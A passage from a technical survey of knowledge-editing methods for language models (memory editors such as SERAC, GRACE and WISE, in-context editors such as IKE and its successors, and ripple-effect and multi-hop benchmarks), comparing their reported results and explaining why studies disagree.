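Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, turned this judgment into a classification problem. They define an edit's scope as the set of inputs whose answers should change because of the edit. For the edit "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", the scope includes rephrasings of the question and "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", which takes some reasoning to connect with the edit. Other questions look very similar to an edit but fall outside its scope.

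Their editor, SERAC, adds three parts to an unchanged base model:

- The edit memory holds every edit as text.
- The scope classifier $g(z,x)$ takes a stored edit $z$ and a new input $x$, and estimates the probability that $x$ is in the edit's scope.
- The counterfactual model $h(z,x)$ is a second language model, often a smaller one, that reads the edit together with the input and answers as though the edit were true.

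The classifier scores each new input against every edit in the memory. SERAC takes the edit with the highest score, $z^*$, and compares that score, $\beta$, with 0.5:

$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases} f_{\text{base}}(x) & \text{if } \beta<0.5\\ h(z^*,x) & \text{if } \beta\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

Suppose the memory holds two edits, one moving the Space Needle to Paris and one moving Gazi University to Glasgow. The scores below are illustrative.

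| Question | Score for the Space Needle edit | Score for the Gazi University edit | Which model answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where would a tourist find the Space Needle? | 0.93 | 0.02 | Counterfactual model | Paris |
| Which city is Pike Place Market in? | 0.21 | 0.03 | Base model | Seattle |

The base model plays no part in the first answer, and it answers the second question as it would have before any editing. SERAC uses only one edit at a time, which limits interference but prevents it from combining two edits, for example to say whether the Space Needle and Gazi University are now in the same country.

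Mitchell and colleagues built two kinds of classifier. The faster one turns the edit and the input into vectors and computes the score as $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between them. The score is 0.5 at a distance of about 0.83, so the scope of each edit is a ball of that radius. The slower one processes both texts together, which lets it compare individual words and numbers.

### Two separate losses

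The classifier trains on edits paired with an in-scope input $x_{\text{in}}$ and an out-of-scope input $x_{\text{out}}$. Its loss is

$$\ell(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log g_\phi(z,x_{\text{in}})+\log(1-g_\phi(z,x_{\text{out}}))\big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the classifier's weights. With the scores in the table, the Space Needle question adds $-\log 0.93$, or 0.07, and the Pike Place question adds $-\log 0.79$, or 0.24. If the classifier had given the Pike Place question a score of 0.9, it would have added 2.30.

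The counterfactual model, with weights $\psi$, trains to give the right answer $y_{\text{in}}$ to an in-scope input when the edit comes with it:

$$\ell(\psi)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\psi(y_{\text{in}}\mid z,x_{\text{in}})\big].$$

It never trains on inputs that the edit doesn't affect, so SERAC depends on the classifier to keep those away from it.

Neither loss involves the base model, so SERAC doesn't need that model's gradients or hidden states, and no one has to choose a layer to edit. The same trained editor can also serve several models. Mitchell and colleagues attached one to T5 question-answering models of different sizes, and it performed almost the same with each.

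### The 2022 experiments

The models in these tests are small by current standards, but the tests were harder than those used for most editors at the time. QA tested T5-large, which has 770 million weights, on ZsRE questions and their rephrasings. QA-hard added questions whose answers follow from the edit, true-or-false questions, and questions that closely resemble the edited ones but whose answers should not change. A fact-checking test gave BERT-base new evidence from Wikipedia revisions. A dialogue test used instructions such as "Topic: bananas Sentiment: negative" to change a chatbot's attitude to a topic.

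Each test applied ten edits at once, although the paper's text gives five for dialogue. The table shows edit success in percent, except for dialogue, where it shows a score out of 100 for having the right attitude while staying on topic.

| Editor | QA | QA-hard | Fact-checking | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.2 | 32.1 | 60.1 | – |
| Lookup of stored answers | 94.4 | 51.5 | 56.5 | – |
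| MEND | 82.3 | 47.8 | 59.8 | 49.4 |
| Retrieve and prompt | 48.7 | 27.8 | 62.7 | 50.6 |
| SERAC | 98.6 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 99.1 |

MEND trains a second network to turn fine-tuning gradients into weight changes. The lookup baseline repeats a stored answer whenever a new question's hidden state is close enough to that of a stored question. This baseline nearly matched SERAC on QA, where rephrasings keep the same answer, but fell far behind on QA-hard, where the answer often differs from the stored one.

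SERAC changed 0.9% of out-of-scope answers on QA, 2.8% on QA-hard and 5.1% on fact-checking. In a separate QA test, it handled 75 edits with almost no loss, while MEND failed almost completely. Applying SERAC's edits one after another gives the same result as applying them together, because both only add entries to the memory.

The retrieve-and-prompt editor used the same classifier as SERAC but put the retrieved edit in the base model's prompt. Only the answering model differed, so the drop on QA from 98.6% with SERAC to 48.7% with retrieve-and-prompt shows how much the trained counterfactual model contributed. This result is weak evidence about current models, which are far better at using a fact in the prompt.

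SERAC's errors on QA-hard usually came from the classifier, which judged 98.5% of the easy in-scope questions correctly but only 85.5% of the hard ones. The counterfactual model answered 98.7% of those hard questions correctly. In fact-checking, the classifier's accuracy fell to 70.6% on claims that resembled the edit but were outside its scope. Some of these claims differ from an edit only in a number, such as 105,000 coronavirus deaths rather than 111,000, and a single vector can easily fail to capture that difference. The slower classifier reduced unwanted changes in fact-checking from 24.7% to 7.4%.

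Classifier mistakes are serious in QA because the counterfactual model rarely answers out-of-scope questions correctly. It answered 12.3% of the easy ones and 4.2% of the hard ones correctly.

### GRACE stores hidden states at one layer

GRACE, which Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) presented in *Aging with GRACE*, brings the memory inside the network without changing its weights. It attaches a list of entries, called a codebook, to one layer. Each entry holds three things:

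- a key, which is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model made the mistake (not a key in ROME's sense)
- a value, which is a replacement for the layer's output, found by 100 steps of gradient descent on the correct answer
- a radius, which sets how close a new hidden state must be to the key

If a new hidden state falls within the radius of its nearest key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. Otherwise, the layer works normally. In models that generate text, GRACE replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

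SERAC learns its scope boundaries from examples, whereas GRACE adjusts its radii as edits arrive. Suppose a codebook has one entry with radius 1, and a new edit arrives at distance 1.5 from its key. If both edits have the same answer, GRACE enlarges the old radius to 2 so one entry covers both. If the answers differ, it adds a second entry and sets both radii to 0.75, half the distance between the keys.

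In T5-small, 1,000 ZsRE edits needed only 137 entries, partly because the edits included rephrasings of the same questions. In GPT-2 XL, the edits replaced false biographical sentences. Almost every replacement was unique, so 1,392 edits needed 1,341 entries.

GRACE doesn't trace where the model stores a fact, but the choice of layer still matters. Hartvigsen and colleagues compared several layers of T5 and found that edits in the middle carried over best to unseen rephrasings, while those in a late layer didn't carry over at all. A suitable layer gives similar hidden states to questions with the same meaning, whether or not the fact is stored there.

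GRACE works less well in larger generative models. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested it on LLaMA-2-7B with 1,000 ZsRE edits. Edit success was 93% and specificity 100%, but generalization was only 8%. They suggest that hidden states in such models are a poor measure of similarity in meaning, so a rephrased question falls outside the radius around every stored edit.

### WISE edits a copy of one matrix

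Wang and colleagues wanted the memory to generalize as trained weights do. Their editor, also called WISE, copies the MLP output matrix $W$ of one layer and trains only the copy, $W'$. For a key $k$, it measures how much the copy would change the layer's output:

$$\Delta_{\text{act}}=\|(W'-W)k\|.$$

WISE records the smallest value of $\Delta_{\text{act}}$ among the edited prompts and uses it as the threshold. An input above the threshold goes through $W'$, and any other input goes through $W$. No separate classifier is needed, but the copy has to store the answers and also react strongly to the right questions. Training therefore adds a second loss for each edited prompt $x_e$ and unrelated prompt $x_i$:

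$$\max(0,\Delta_{\text{act}}(x_i)-a)+\max(0,b-\Delta_{\text{act}}(x_e))+\max(0,c-\Delta_{\text{act}}(x_e)+\Delta_{\text{act}}(x_i)).$$

Suppose the limits are $a=5$, $b=20$ and $c=10$, and an unrelated prompt scores 8 while an edited one scores 17. The penalties are 3 because the unrelated prompt is above $a$, 3 because the edited prompt is below $b$, and 1 because the gap between them is smaller than $c$. Training then pushes the two values apart. Removing this loss lowered specificity after 1,000 edits from 100% to 72%, but raised edit success from 77% to 84%.

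To reduce interference, WISE splits the edits into groups, trains a random subset of the copy's weights on each group, and merges the results. A variant keeps several copies and sends each question to the copy that reacts most strongly. After 3,000 edits, this variant averaged 73% across edit success, generalization and specificity. It would have averaged 82% if every question had gone to the right copy.

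Of the memory editors here, WISE makes the strongest assumption about location. It follows earlier work in editing the MLP output matrix, and it works only in some layers. In LLaMA-2-7B, editing the first two layers or the last one failed, with specificity as low as 9.6%, while editing layer 26 gave about 80% edit success and generalization, with perfect specificity. Layer 26 is much deeper, relative to the number of layers in the model, than the layers MEMIT edits in GPT-J. Wang and colleagues chose late layers partly because hidden states change little there. That is a reason to put new facts in those layers, but it isn't evidence that the old facts are stored there.

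### How GRACE and WISE have done since

Later studies report conflicting results for both editors. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, made 1,000 sequential edits to LLaMA-3. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, made one edit at a time and cleared the memory before the next. The table shows edit success, then generalization, in percent.

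| Comparison | Edits | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ZsRE, LLaMA-2-7B | 1,000 in sequence | 93 / 8 | 77 / 72 |
| Jung and colleagues, ZsRE, LLaMA-3-8B | 1,000 in sequence | 28.5 / 27.1 | – |
| Yang and colleagues (LocFT-BF), ZsRE, LLaMA-3-8B | 3,000 in sequence | – | 4.2 / 3.5 |
| Yang and colleagues (*FisherEdit*), CounterFact, LLaMA-3-8B | 975 in sequence | 21.8 / 26.2 | 43.6 / 42.3 |
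| Singh, CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B | One at a time | 0.0 / 0.6 | 100 / 85.5 |

WISE does very well with one edit but much worse with thousands, at least when the model has to write its answer freely, as in the LocFT-BF test. In that test, its edit success on CounterFact was also low, between 19.8% and 25.1% across three models.

GRACE's scores are harder to interpret. In Jung and colleagues' test, it scored 28.5%, the same as the unedited model. Singh blames a similar failure on radii that rarely cover rephrased questions. That can explain poor generalization, but an edited prompt should always match its own key. Scores near zero on that prompt suggest that the stored value didn't produce the answer, or that the code or scoring differed from the original.

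WISE's measured success depends on how edits are scored. In a smaller test on GPT-J, the software's own metric counted 141 of 147 edits as successful, but the new answer appeared in only 66.7% of the model's generated texts. Singh attributes the gap to routing errors during generation.

### Testing the scope judgment

Singh argues that the usual benchmarks don't measure scope at all, though it may be the hard part of memory editing. On 1,689 questions from three datasets, he tested every action available to his memory editor, INLAY, which can repeat the stored answer, reason from the retrieved text, or leave the base model to answer alone. A perfect router, which always chose the best action, scored 78.74%, exactly the same as a fixed rule that always used the memory.

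The correct answer to every question was an edited one, so ignoring the memory was never the only correct choice. Singh then deleted the relevant edit for about half of the questions. This made ignoring the memory the only correct choice for 52 questions, and perfect routing scored 4.2 points higher than the fixed rule.

Singh's claim goes too far if it includes specificity prompts, where the editor should ignore its memory. When Jung and colleagues removed the scope check from their editor, LightEdit, specificity on ZsRE fell from 99.7% to 46.1%. Singh's result does show that edit success and generalization scores indicate almost nothing about whether a memory editor ignores its memory when it should.

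He also found a weakness in rules that, like SERAC's, use only the highest score. On one dataset, raising the required confidence from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions, because even the wrong matches scored above 0.97. The gap between the best match and the others was a better guide, since a score of 0.99 means little if four unrelated edits score 0.98.

### What an external memory costs

SERAC's classifier and counterfactual model must be trained on edits with in-scope and out-of-scope examples, and what they learn may not carry over to other kinds of edit. Jung and colleagues report this problem for RECIPE, a later editor that trains a model to use retrieved facts. RECIPE averaged 93.8% on ZsRE but 54.7% on RIPE, a dataset about the consequences of edits.

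LightEdit needs less training because it trains only the scope check, on 1,000 examples. It stores facts as text, retrieves the five most relevant, and uses this classifier to accept or reject each one at a threshold of 0.5. The large model then answers with the accepted facts in its prompt, while LightEdit lowers the probability of the old answer's first token. Because the large model answers, LightEdit doesn't need SERAC's small answering model, which Wang and colleagues criticized as too weak to generalize well. They based that criticism on results from DEFER, a simplified relative of SERAC that trains without SERAC's large set of example edits, so it is weak evidence about SERAC itself.

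After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3, LightEdit had 95.4% edit success and 94.8% generalization on ZsRE, and 99.7% and 81.4% on CounterFact. Average performance on general benchmarks was unchanged. These results suggest that a good scope check can largely overcome poor handling of rephrased questions, which *ManiEdit* (2026) lists as a general limitation of memory editors.

INLAY needs no training for each edit. It stores a question and its answer as a row in a table, finds the row with a separate sentence encoder, and raises the scores of the answer's tokens as the model generates text. Adding a row takes 5 to 15 milliseconds. The model can only repeat the stored answer, not reason with the new fact, because INLAY raises the token scores at the end of the model's computation. INLAY also makes scope errors. On CounterFact in GPT-J, specificity was 82.6% even though the memory held just one edit at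 a time.

Stored edits take up little space. SERAC uses about 3 kilobytes per edit, so 100,000 edits would take roughly 300 megabytes, far less than a large model's weights. But searching the memory and checking its entries takes time. SERAC's slower classifier raised the time for a fact-checking answer from 7 to 19 milliseconds, and GRACE made T5-small 1.32 times slower. LightEdit took 0.202 seconds per answer, compared with 0.184 for a model edited with AlphaEdit. WISE limits the memory's growth by merging edits into one copy, which adds about 3% to the running time however many edits it holds.

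Mitchell and colleagues also suggested limiting the memory by periodically training a copy of the base model to imitate the whole system, then emptying the memory. That would turn the stored facts into ordinary weight changes and bring back the risk of interference. Newer designs mostly keep the memory and improve the scope check. For models that process images as well as text, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes an editor that retrieves a likely entry, then uses a trained component to check whether it applies.

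With any of these designs, a person who has the weights can run the base model without the wrapper and get the old answer, because the weights still contain the old fact. This matters little when a company controls access to its model, but external edits are easy to avoid in a model that anyone can download.

Edits stored outside the weights are easy to remove if they turn out to be wrong. Deleting an INLAY row removes the edit completely, and operators can inspect and detach GRACE's codebook. Singh suggests that such memories could help with legal demands to delete personal data, but this applies only to data stored in the memory, not to what the model learned in training. He also warns that someone with access to the memory could quickly insert false facts and leave little trace, so operators should protect the memory as carefully as the weights.

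## Can a prompt replace an edit to the weights?

When the new fact is in the prompt, the model has to determine which questions the fact affects, whereas SERAC uses a scope classifier for this. Prompting needs no access to the weights, so it also works on models available only through an online service. It has usually outperformed weight edits on questions about the consequences of a new fact, but it often disrupts answers about neighbouring facts and becomes harder to manage as edits accumulate.

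### Three kinds of demonstration

The simplest method writes the new fact in front of the question. Models then tend to repeat the new answer even when the question is about something else. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, tried to prevent this with demonstrations, which are worked examples of how to use a new fact. Their editor, IKE (In-Context Knowledge Editing), uses three kinds:

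- A copy demonstration states a new fact and then repeats it.
- An update demonstration states a new fact and applies it to a rephrased prompt.
- A retain demonstration states a new fact and then gives the old answer to a prompt about a different subject.

Here is a short invented prompt in IKE's format, with one demonstration of each kind:

```
New Fact: The Colosseum is in the city of Oslo.
Prompt: The Colosseum is in the city of Oslo.

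New Fact: The Colosseum is in the city of Oslo.
Prompt: Visitors can find the Colosseum in Oslo.

New Fact: The Colosseum is in the city of Oslo.
Prompt: The Trevi Fountain is in the city of Rome.

New Fact: The Space Needle is in the city of Paris.
Prompt: You can find the Space Needle in the city of
```

The last pair of lines contains the actual edit, and the model should continue with "Paris". If the last line were "Pike Place Market is in the city of", the model should continue with "Seattle".

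A full prompt has 32 demonstrations (4 copy, 12 update and 16 retain). To choose them, IKE encodes the edit, with its old and new answers, as a vector using a sentence encoder. It encodes the roughly 20,000 CounterFact records outside the test set the same way and takes those with the most similar vectors. The closest matches go last, next to the question.

The table shows the original results on GPT-J in percent, with three variants of IKE at the bottom.

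| Editor | Edit success | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 |
| New fact alone | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| IKE without update demonstrations | 100 | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| IKE without retain demonstrations | 100 | 99.8 | 11.5 |
| IKE with randomly chosen demonstrations | 100 | 95.8 | 45.0 |

IKE nearly matched ROME without changing any weights, and the retain demonstrations were essential. It did even better in the 175-billion-weight OPT model, with 98.8% generalization and 85.1% specificity.

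Zheng and colleagues also report a 30-point gain in specificity over ROME, which seems to contradict the table because it uses a different measure. This measure is the average probability of the old answer minus that of the new one on neighbouring prompts. The margin was 35.2 points with IKE, 5.0 with ROME and 7.4 in the unedited model. It is hard to call IKE's result preservation, because IKE moved the margin much further from its original value than ROME did.

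IKE had a clearer advantage on other facts about the edited subject. An imprecise edit could make "Paris" more likely as the answer to any question about the Space Needle, including who designed it. Zheng and colleagues counted an edit as a failure if the new answer's probability for the edited relation was less than 1.1 times its probability for the subject's other relations. ROME failed on 24.1% of edits and IKE on 1.7%.

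These specificity tests keep the new fact in the prompt even when the question concerns a neighbouring fact. A low score therefore reflects distraction by the prompt rather than lasting damage to the model, and a good scope check could prevent this distraction by leaving the fact out. The weakness persists in later models. On ZsRE, *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 99.6% edit success and 99.2% generalization for IKE in Llama-2-7B, but only 64.1% specificity.

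### Choosing demonstrations by their effect

IKE selects demonstrations by their similarity to the edit, whether or not they help. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (Nafee, Jiang and colleagues, October 2025) presented DR-IKE, which uses the model's answers to learn which "retain" demonstrations to include. A small network scores the candidates. Each time one is added to the prompt, the language model answers a question about the edited fact, and the network receives a reward of +1 for the new answer or −1 for any other. A score threshold determines when to stop adding demonstrations, and it rises during training whenever an extra demonstration turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

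Training used 300 edits and needed only the language model's answers, so the method works through an online service. In Llama-3.1-8B, shorter prompts cut the time per test from 6.5 to 3.8 seconds. However, specificity fell by 10 points because the reward depends only on the edited question, not on neighbouring facts. A simpler variant, which kept the better-ranked half of the retain demonstrations, reached 86% edit success, compared with 76% for IKE and 89% for DR-IKE. Its specificity was slightly higher than IKE's.

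In August 2026, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the faulty reward. Their editor, MO-IKE, chooses and orders all three kinds of demonstration and can stop at any point. Its reward for a finished prompt is

$$r=E-\lambda_1(1-G)-\lambda_2(1-S).$$

$E$ is 1 if the model gives the new answer to the edited question, $G$ is 1 if it also does so for a rephrasing, and $S$ is 1 if it keeps the old answer about a neighbouring fact. Each is otherwise 0. Both weights $\lambda$ are 1. A prompt that passes all three tests gets a reward of 1, and one that fails only the $S$ test gets 0. DR-IKE would give both the same reward. For each edit, training compares eight prompts and makes the choices in the better ones more likely.

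Over five runs in Llama-3.2-3B, MO-IKE averaged 63.4% specificity, compared with 41.0% for DR-IKE. Its edit success was also higher (91.1% versus 87.1%), but its generalization was slightly lower (77.7% versus 79.1%). The penalties explain only part of the improvement in specificity. In a single-run comparison, specificity was 34.7% for DR-IKE, 50.0% for MO-IKE without penalties and 57.7% with them. More of the gain apparently came from being able to choose among all the demonstrations, together with other changes to the training.

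A retriever trained with Llama-3.2-3B worked just as well for Mistral-7B without retraining. But on UniEdit, a dataset of 311,000 edits from many fields, MO-IKE reached only 51.3% edit success, 28.3% generalization and 14.3% specificity with Llama-3.2-3B. It still had the best combined score of the five prompting methods in that test.

### Replacing the demonstrations with trained tokens

Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026), in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, removed the demonstrations altogether. They add up to ten special tokens before the new fact and ten after it, and train only the vectors that represent those tokens. The main loss is

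$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\text{tokens}}\,\|\,P_{\text{IKE}}\big],$$

where $P_{\text{tokens}}$ is the model's distribution over next words with the short prompt, and $P_{\text{IKE}}$ is its distribution with the full set of demonstrations. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. For questions about neighbouring facts, training uses the unedited model's output as the target instead. This probably explains how the tokens surpassed IKE on specificity.

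For Qwen2.5-7B, the average prompt shrank from 959 tokens to 58, and the time per answer fell from 0.17 to 0.03 seconds. Training took about 15 and a half hours. Youssef and colleagues calculate that the time saved makes up for the training time after 398,000 answers. Training also needs gradients from the model, so a customer who can only send prompts to an online service cannot do it.

The table compares all three methods with IKE on CounterFact. Each cell shows IKE's score, then the newer method's, in percent.

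| Method and model | Edit success | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR-IKE, Llama-3.1-8B | 76 → 89 | 67 → 81 | 76 → 66 |
| DR-IKE, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 → 91 | 52 → 83 | 57 → 46 |
| Persuasion tokens, Llama-3-8B | 100 → 100 | 99.3 → 99.8 | 84.4 → 88.6 |
| Persuasion tokens, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 → 100 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 73.8 → 84.0 |
| MO-IKE, Llama-3.2-3B | 78.0 → 92.0 | 68.0 → 79.0 | 52.0 → 57.7 |
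| MO-IKE, Qwen3-4B | 98.7 → 98.3 | 94.7 → 94.3 | 46.3 → 53.0 |

IKE's edit success in the Llama models ranges from 76% to 100%, so some of the gains for DR-IKE and MO-IKE may come from comparing them with a weak run of IKE. In Qwen3-4B, the newest model in the table, IKE's edit success and generalization were already close to the maximum, and only its specificity was poor.

### Testing the consequences of an edit

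A rephrased question tests only the edited fact. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use the term "ripple effects" for the changes to other facts that should follow from an edit, and they built the RippleEdits benchmark to test them.

Cohen and colleagues built the benchmark from Wikidata, a public database of triples. Half of the benchmark's 4,000 edits are facts that had recently entered the database. The rest are false, made by swapping the object for another of the same type, such as naming a different person as Bill Gates's wife. For each of 54 relations, the researchers wrote rules about which other facts depend on it. A program applied these rules to the database and turned the results into an average of 19 to 27 questions per edit.

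One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edit leads to six kinds of test:

| Question | Correct answer after the edit | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince | A logical consequence |
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession | Another fact about the new object |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe | A path that leads to the edited subject |
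| Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Nicholas Carminowe | Another name for the subject |
| Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson | An existing answer that should remain |
| Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before | A relation that the edit should not affect |

Cohen and colleagues compared ROME, MEMIT and MEND with a one-sentence prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact. The prompt did best overall. Averaged over the three groups of edits, it beat ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 points in LLaMA-7B. On randomly chosen facts in LLaMA-7B, the prompt averaged 82.5% and ROME averaged 48.7%.

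ROME was especially bad at preserving relations that should have stayed the same. For popular subjects in LLaMA-7B, it kept only 20.6% of those answers, compared with 78.0% for the prompt. This fits how ROME works, since its key represents the subject regardless of the question.

The two methods also failed differently. In a sample of LLaMA-7B's wrong answers, 71% of those given with the prompt were abstentions, such as "unknown", and 18% were incorrect names or unrelated text. With ROME, the figures were 45% and 34.5%. An abstention is usually less harmful than the other mistakes, but it is still a mistake. GPT-3 abstained often and got only about a third of the logical consequences right for recent and popular facts.

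Cohen and colleagues scored each method only on edits it had made successfully, and only on test questions whose underlying facts the model already knew, so the methods were tested on somewhat different questions. The ranking also depends on the model. In *RIPPLECOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the benchmark's popular facts and found the same order in Vicuna-7B, where the "Imagine that" prompt scored 82.0% and ROME 68.7%. In the older GPT-J, the prompt scored only 26.1% and ROME 48.4%.

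### Questions that need several facts

*MQuAKE* (2023) tests longer chains of facts. Each question links two to four facts, called hops, and an edit to one or more of them changes the final answer. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also name a different person as the prime minister's spouse.

MeLLo, the editor introduced with the benchmark, stores edits as text and answers questions one hop at a time. Suppose an edit changes the actress Ellie Kemper's citizenship to Croatian, and a question asks for the head of state of her country.

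1. The model writes the sub-question "What is Ellie Kemper's country of citizenship?" and answers from memory, "United States".
2. A retriever finds the stored edit that best matches the sub-question, which says she is a citizen of Croatia.
3. The model checks whether the edit contradicts its answer. It does, so the model adopts "Croatia".
4. The model asks who is head of state of Croatia and answers from memory, "Zoran Milanović". The closest stored edit doesn't contradict this, so the answer stands.

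Zhao and colleagues' own editor, RippleCoT, puts five demonstrations in the prompt, each with a new fact, a question, the written reasoning and the answer. The table shows the percentage of MQuAKE questions on false edits answered correctly with each editor.

| Editor | GPT-J | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 18.1 | 12.2 |
| MEMIT | 12.3 | 9.0 |
| "Imagine that" and the new fact | 67.2 | 20.6 |
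| MeLLo | 41.2 | 33.8 |
| RippleCoT | 81.7 | 87.3 |

The weight editors did worst in both models. The exact gaps are less certain, because another table in the same paper gives MeLLo 20.3% in both models. RippleCoT took its demonstrations from MQuAKE, so they closely resembled the test questions.

The benchmark has a more serious flaw when many edits are active at once. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) describes running it with the edits for one question at a time or for as many as 3,000 questions together. In the larger setting, an edit meant for one question can change the correct answer to another. For example, if another question came with an edit to Croatia's head of state, "Zoran Milanović" would no longer be right, but the benchmark would still expect it. *DeepEdit* (2024) found such conflicts in 998 of the 3,000 questions in the standard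 subset.

A model can also reach the right answer through wrong steps. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore introduced a stricter score that counts an answer only if every intermediate answer is correct. Zhong, Lu and colleagues argue in *MQuAKE-Remastered* that multi-hop editing can't advance without more reliable evaluation.

### Why a fact in the prompt is easier to combine

ROME and MEMIT may have trouble with chains because of where they make their edits. Suppose MEMIT changes Croatia's head of state in GPT-J. The edit is in layers 3 to 8 and responds to the key for "Croatia". The question about Ellie Kemper's country doesn't mention Croatia, so the model has to infer the country internally. If it does this above layer 8, the edited layers have already run, and the new fact has no effect.

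An edit to Kemper's citizenship takes effect because her name is in the question, but it has a different problem. The gradient search chose a value that makes the model answer "Croatia", and that value may not lead the later layers to the other facts the model knows about Croatia.

A prompt avoids both problems if the model writes out its steps. Attention can read the new fact at any layer, and once the model has written "Croatia", the word becomes part of the input and passes through every layer. Writing out the steps should also help a weight edit, because the written word would supply the missing key. Some of the prompt's advantage may therefore come from the written steps rather than from having the new fact in the prompt.

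Zhao and colleagues' results support the claim that written reasoning steps help. Every prompt they tried with Vicuna-7B contained the new fact, but accuracy rose from 20.6% to 87.3% when the demonstrations included reasoning. Adding only the instruction to think step by step gave 20.0%, so the model needed examples of how to break up the question.

The account of what happens between layers is still an inference, because final-answer scores don't show which step of the reasoning failed. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses a more informative design in GPT-J. It varies the edited layer, puts the edited fact in the first hop of 240 questions and the second hop of 359, and asks about the hops both separately and together. A model that answers both hops correctly but fails the combined question has the facts but can't connect them.

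### Thousands of edits

A prompt can hold only a limited amount of text. At IKE's average of 959 tokens per edit, 3,000 edits would take about 2.9 million tokens. With persuasion tokens, the same edits would take roughly 174,000 tokens. Some current models could accept a prompt of that length, but every answer would be slower.

Edits can interfere with one another even when they all fit in the prompt. When Youssef and colleagues put 100 other edits between the relevant one and the question, edit success and generalization stayed above 98%. But specificity fell from 90.2% to 74.8% in Llama-3-8B and from 86.2% to 72.8% in Qwen2.5-14B, though it hardly changed in GPT-J.

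Memory editors avoid this by retrieving only the relevant edits, but retrieval errors compound when a question needs several searches. If each search finds the right edit 90% of the time, three searches all succeed only about 73% of the time. Searching with the original question is riskier, because the question about Kemper's country doesn't mention Croatia, so it is a poor match for an edit about Croatia's head of state. MeLLo avoids this mismatch by searching again after each step.

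Zhao and colleagues report that MeLLo's accuracy in GPT-3 fell from 68.7% with one question's edits in memory to 41.2% with the edits for 3,000 questions. Some of that drop may come from the conflicts in the benchmark rather than from poor retrieval. RippleCoT, which also retrieves facts in several rounds, scored 85.7% in Vicuna-7B with the edits for 3,000 questions. That score is suspiciously high, because an editor that used every stored fact correctly would be marked wrong on the 998 conflicting questions and score about 67%. Either the test avoided the conflicts, or RippleCoT often missed the edits that caused them.

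Weight editors also have trouble with long lists of edits. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the number of edits and the complexity of the knowledge, and found that a simple retrieval baseline beat every weight editor they tested in every condition. They also conclude that weight editing consistently damages a model's core abilities. Other evidence, such as the tests of LocFT-BF and CrispEdit, is more mixed.

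### When the model keeps its old answer

A new fact in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, and the model may still give the old answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests of MO-IKE, the "Imagine that" prompt reached only 36.3% edit success in Mistral-7B and 55.3% in Llama-3.2-3B. It reached 91.0% in Qwen3-4B, so the problem may be smaller in newer models.

Retain demonstrations can make the conflict worse, because they show the model giving its old answers. One edit in the MO-IKE tests changed the language of the Russian animator Ivan Ivanov-Vano to French. With IKE's prompt, the model still answered "Russian". With DR-IKE, which dropped all the retain demonstrations, the model answered "French" but also gave "French" for Vladimir Smirnov, whose language should have stayed Russian. With MO-IKE, which mixed the three kinds of demonstration, the model got both answers right.

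Wang and colleagues also tested a retriever designed for ordinary question answering, with Qwen2.5-7B as the language model. When the retrieved text contradicted what the model had learned, the model often replied that it couldn't determine the answer. Edit success was 83.0%, but specificity was only 8.0%.

Most of these tests use deliberately false facts, such as the Space Needle being in Paris, so it is reasonable for a model to resist them. Genuine updates, such as a new prime minister, are more plausible and probably meet less resistance. Making models accept whatever the prompt states would also be risky. Youssef and colleagues warn that persuasion tokens could make it easier to carry out prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions or false claims in text that the model reads.

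## Why do studies rank the same editors so differently?

Two papers tested AlphaEdit on CounterFact in Qwen2.5-7B and got very different results. The FisherEdit paper (Yang and colleagues) reports 100% edit success, while the LocFT-BF paper (a separate Yang and colleagues) reports 32.2%. The ranking of the editors changes too. MEMIT scored 64.2% in the FisherEdit paper, far behind AlphaEdit, and 68.4% in the LocFT-BF paper, more than twice AlphaEdit's score.

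The gap is even wider for Mistral-7B, where AlphaEdit scored 99.9% in one paper and 6.7% in the other, although the two papers used different versions of the model.

### What differed between the two tests

| | FisherEdit paper | LocFT-BF paper |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | 975 | 3,000 |
| Batch size | 100 | Tuned for each editor, value not listed |
| Edited layers | 4 to 8 | Official settings, not listed |
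| Ridge weight | 1 | Official settings, not listed |
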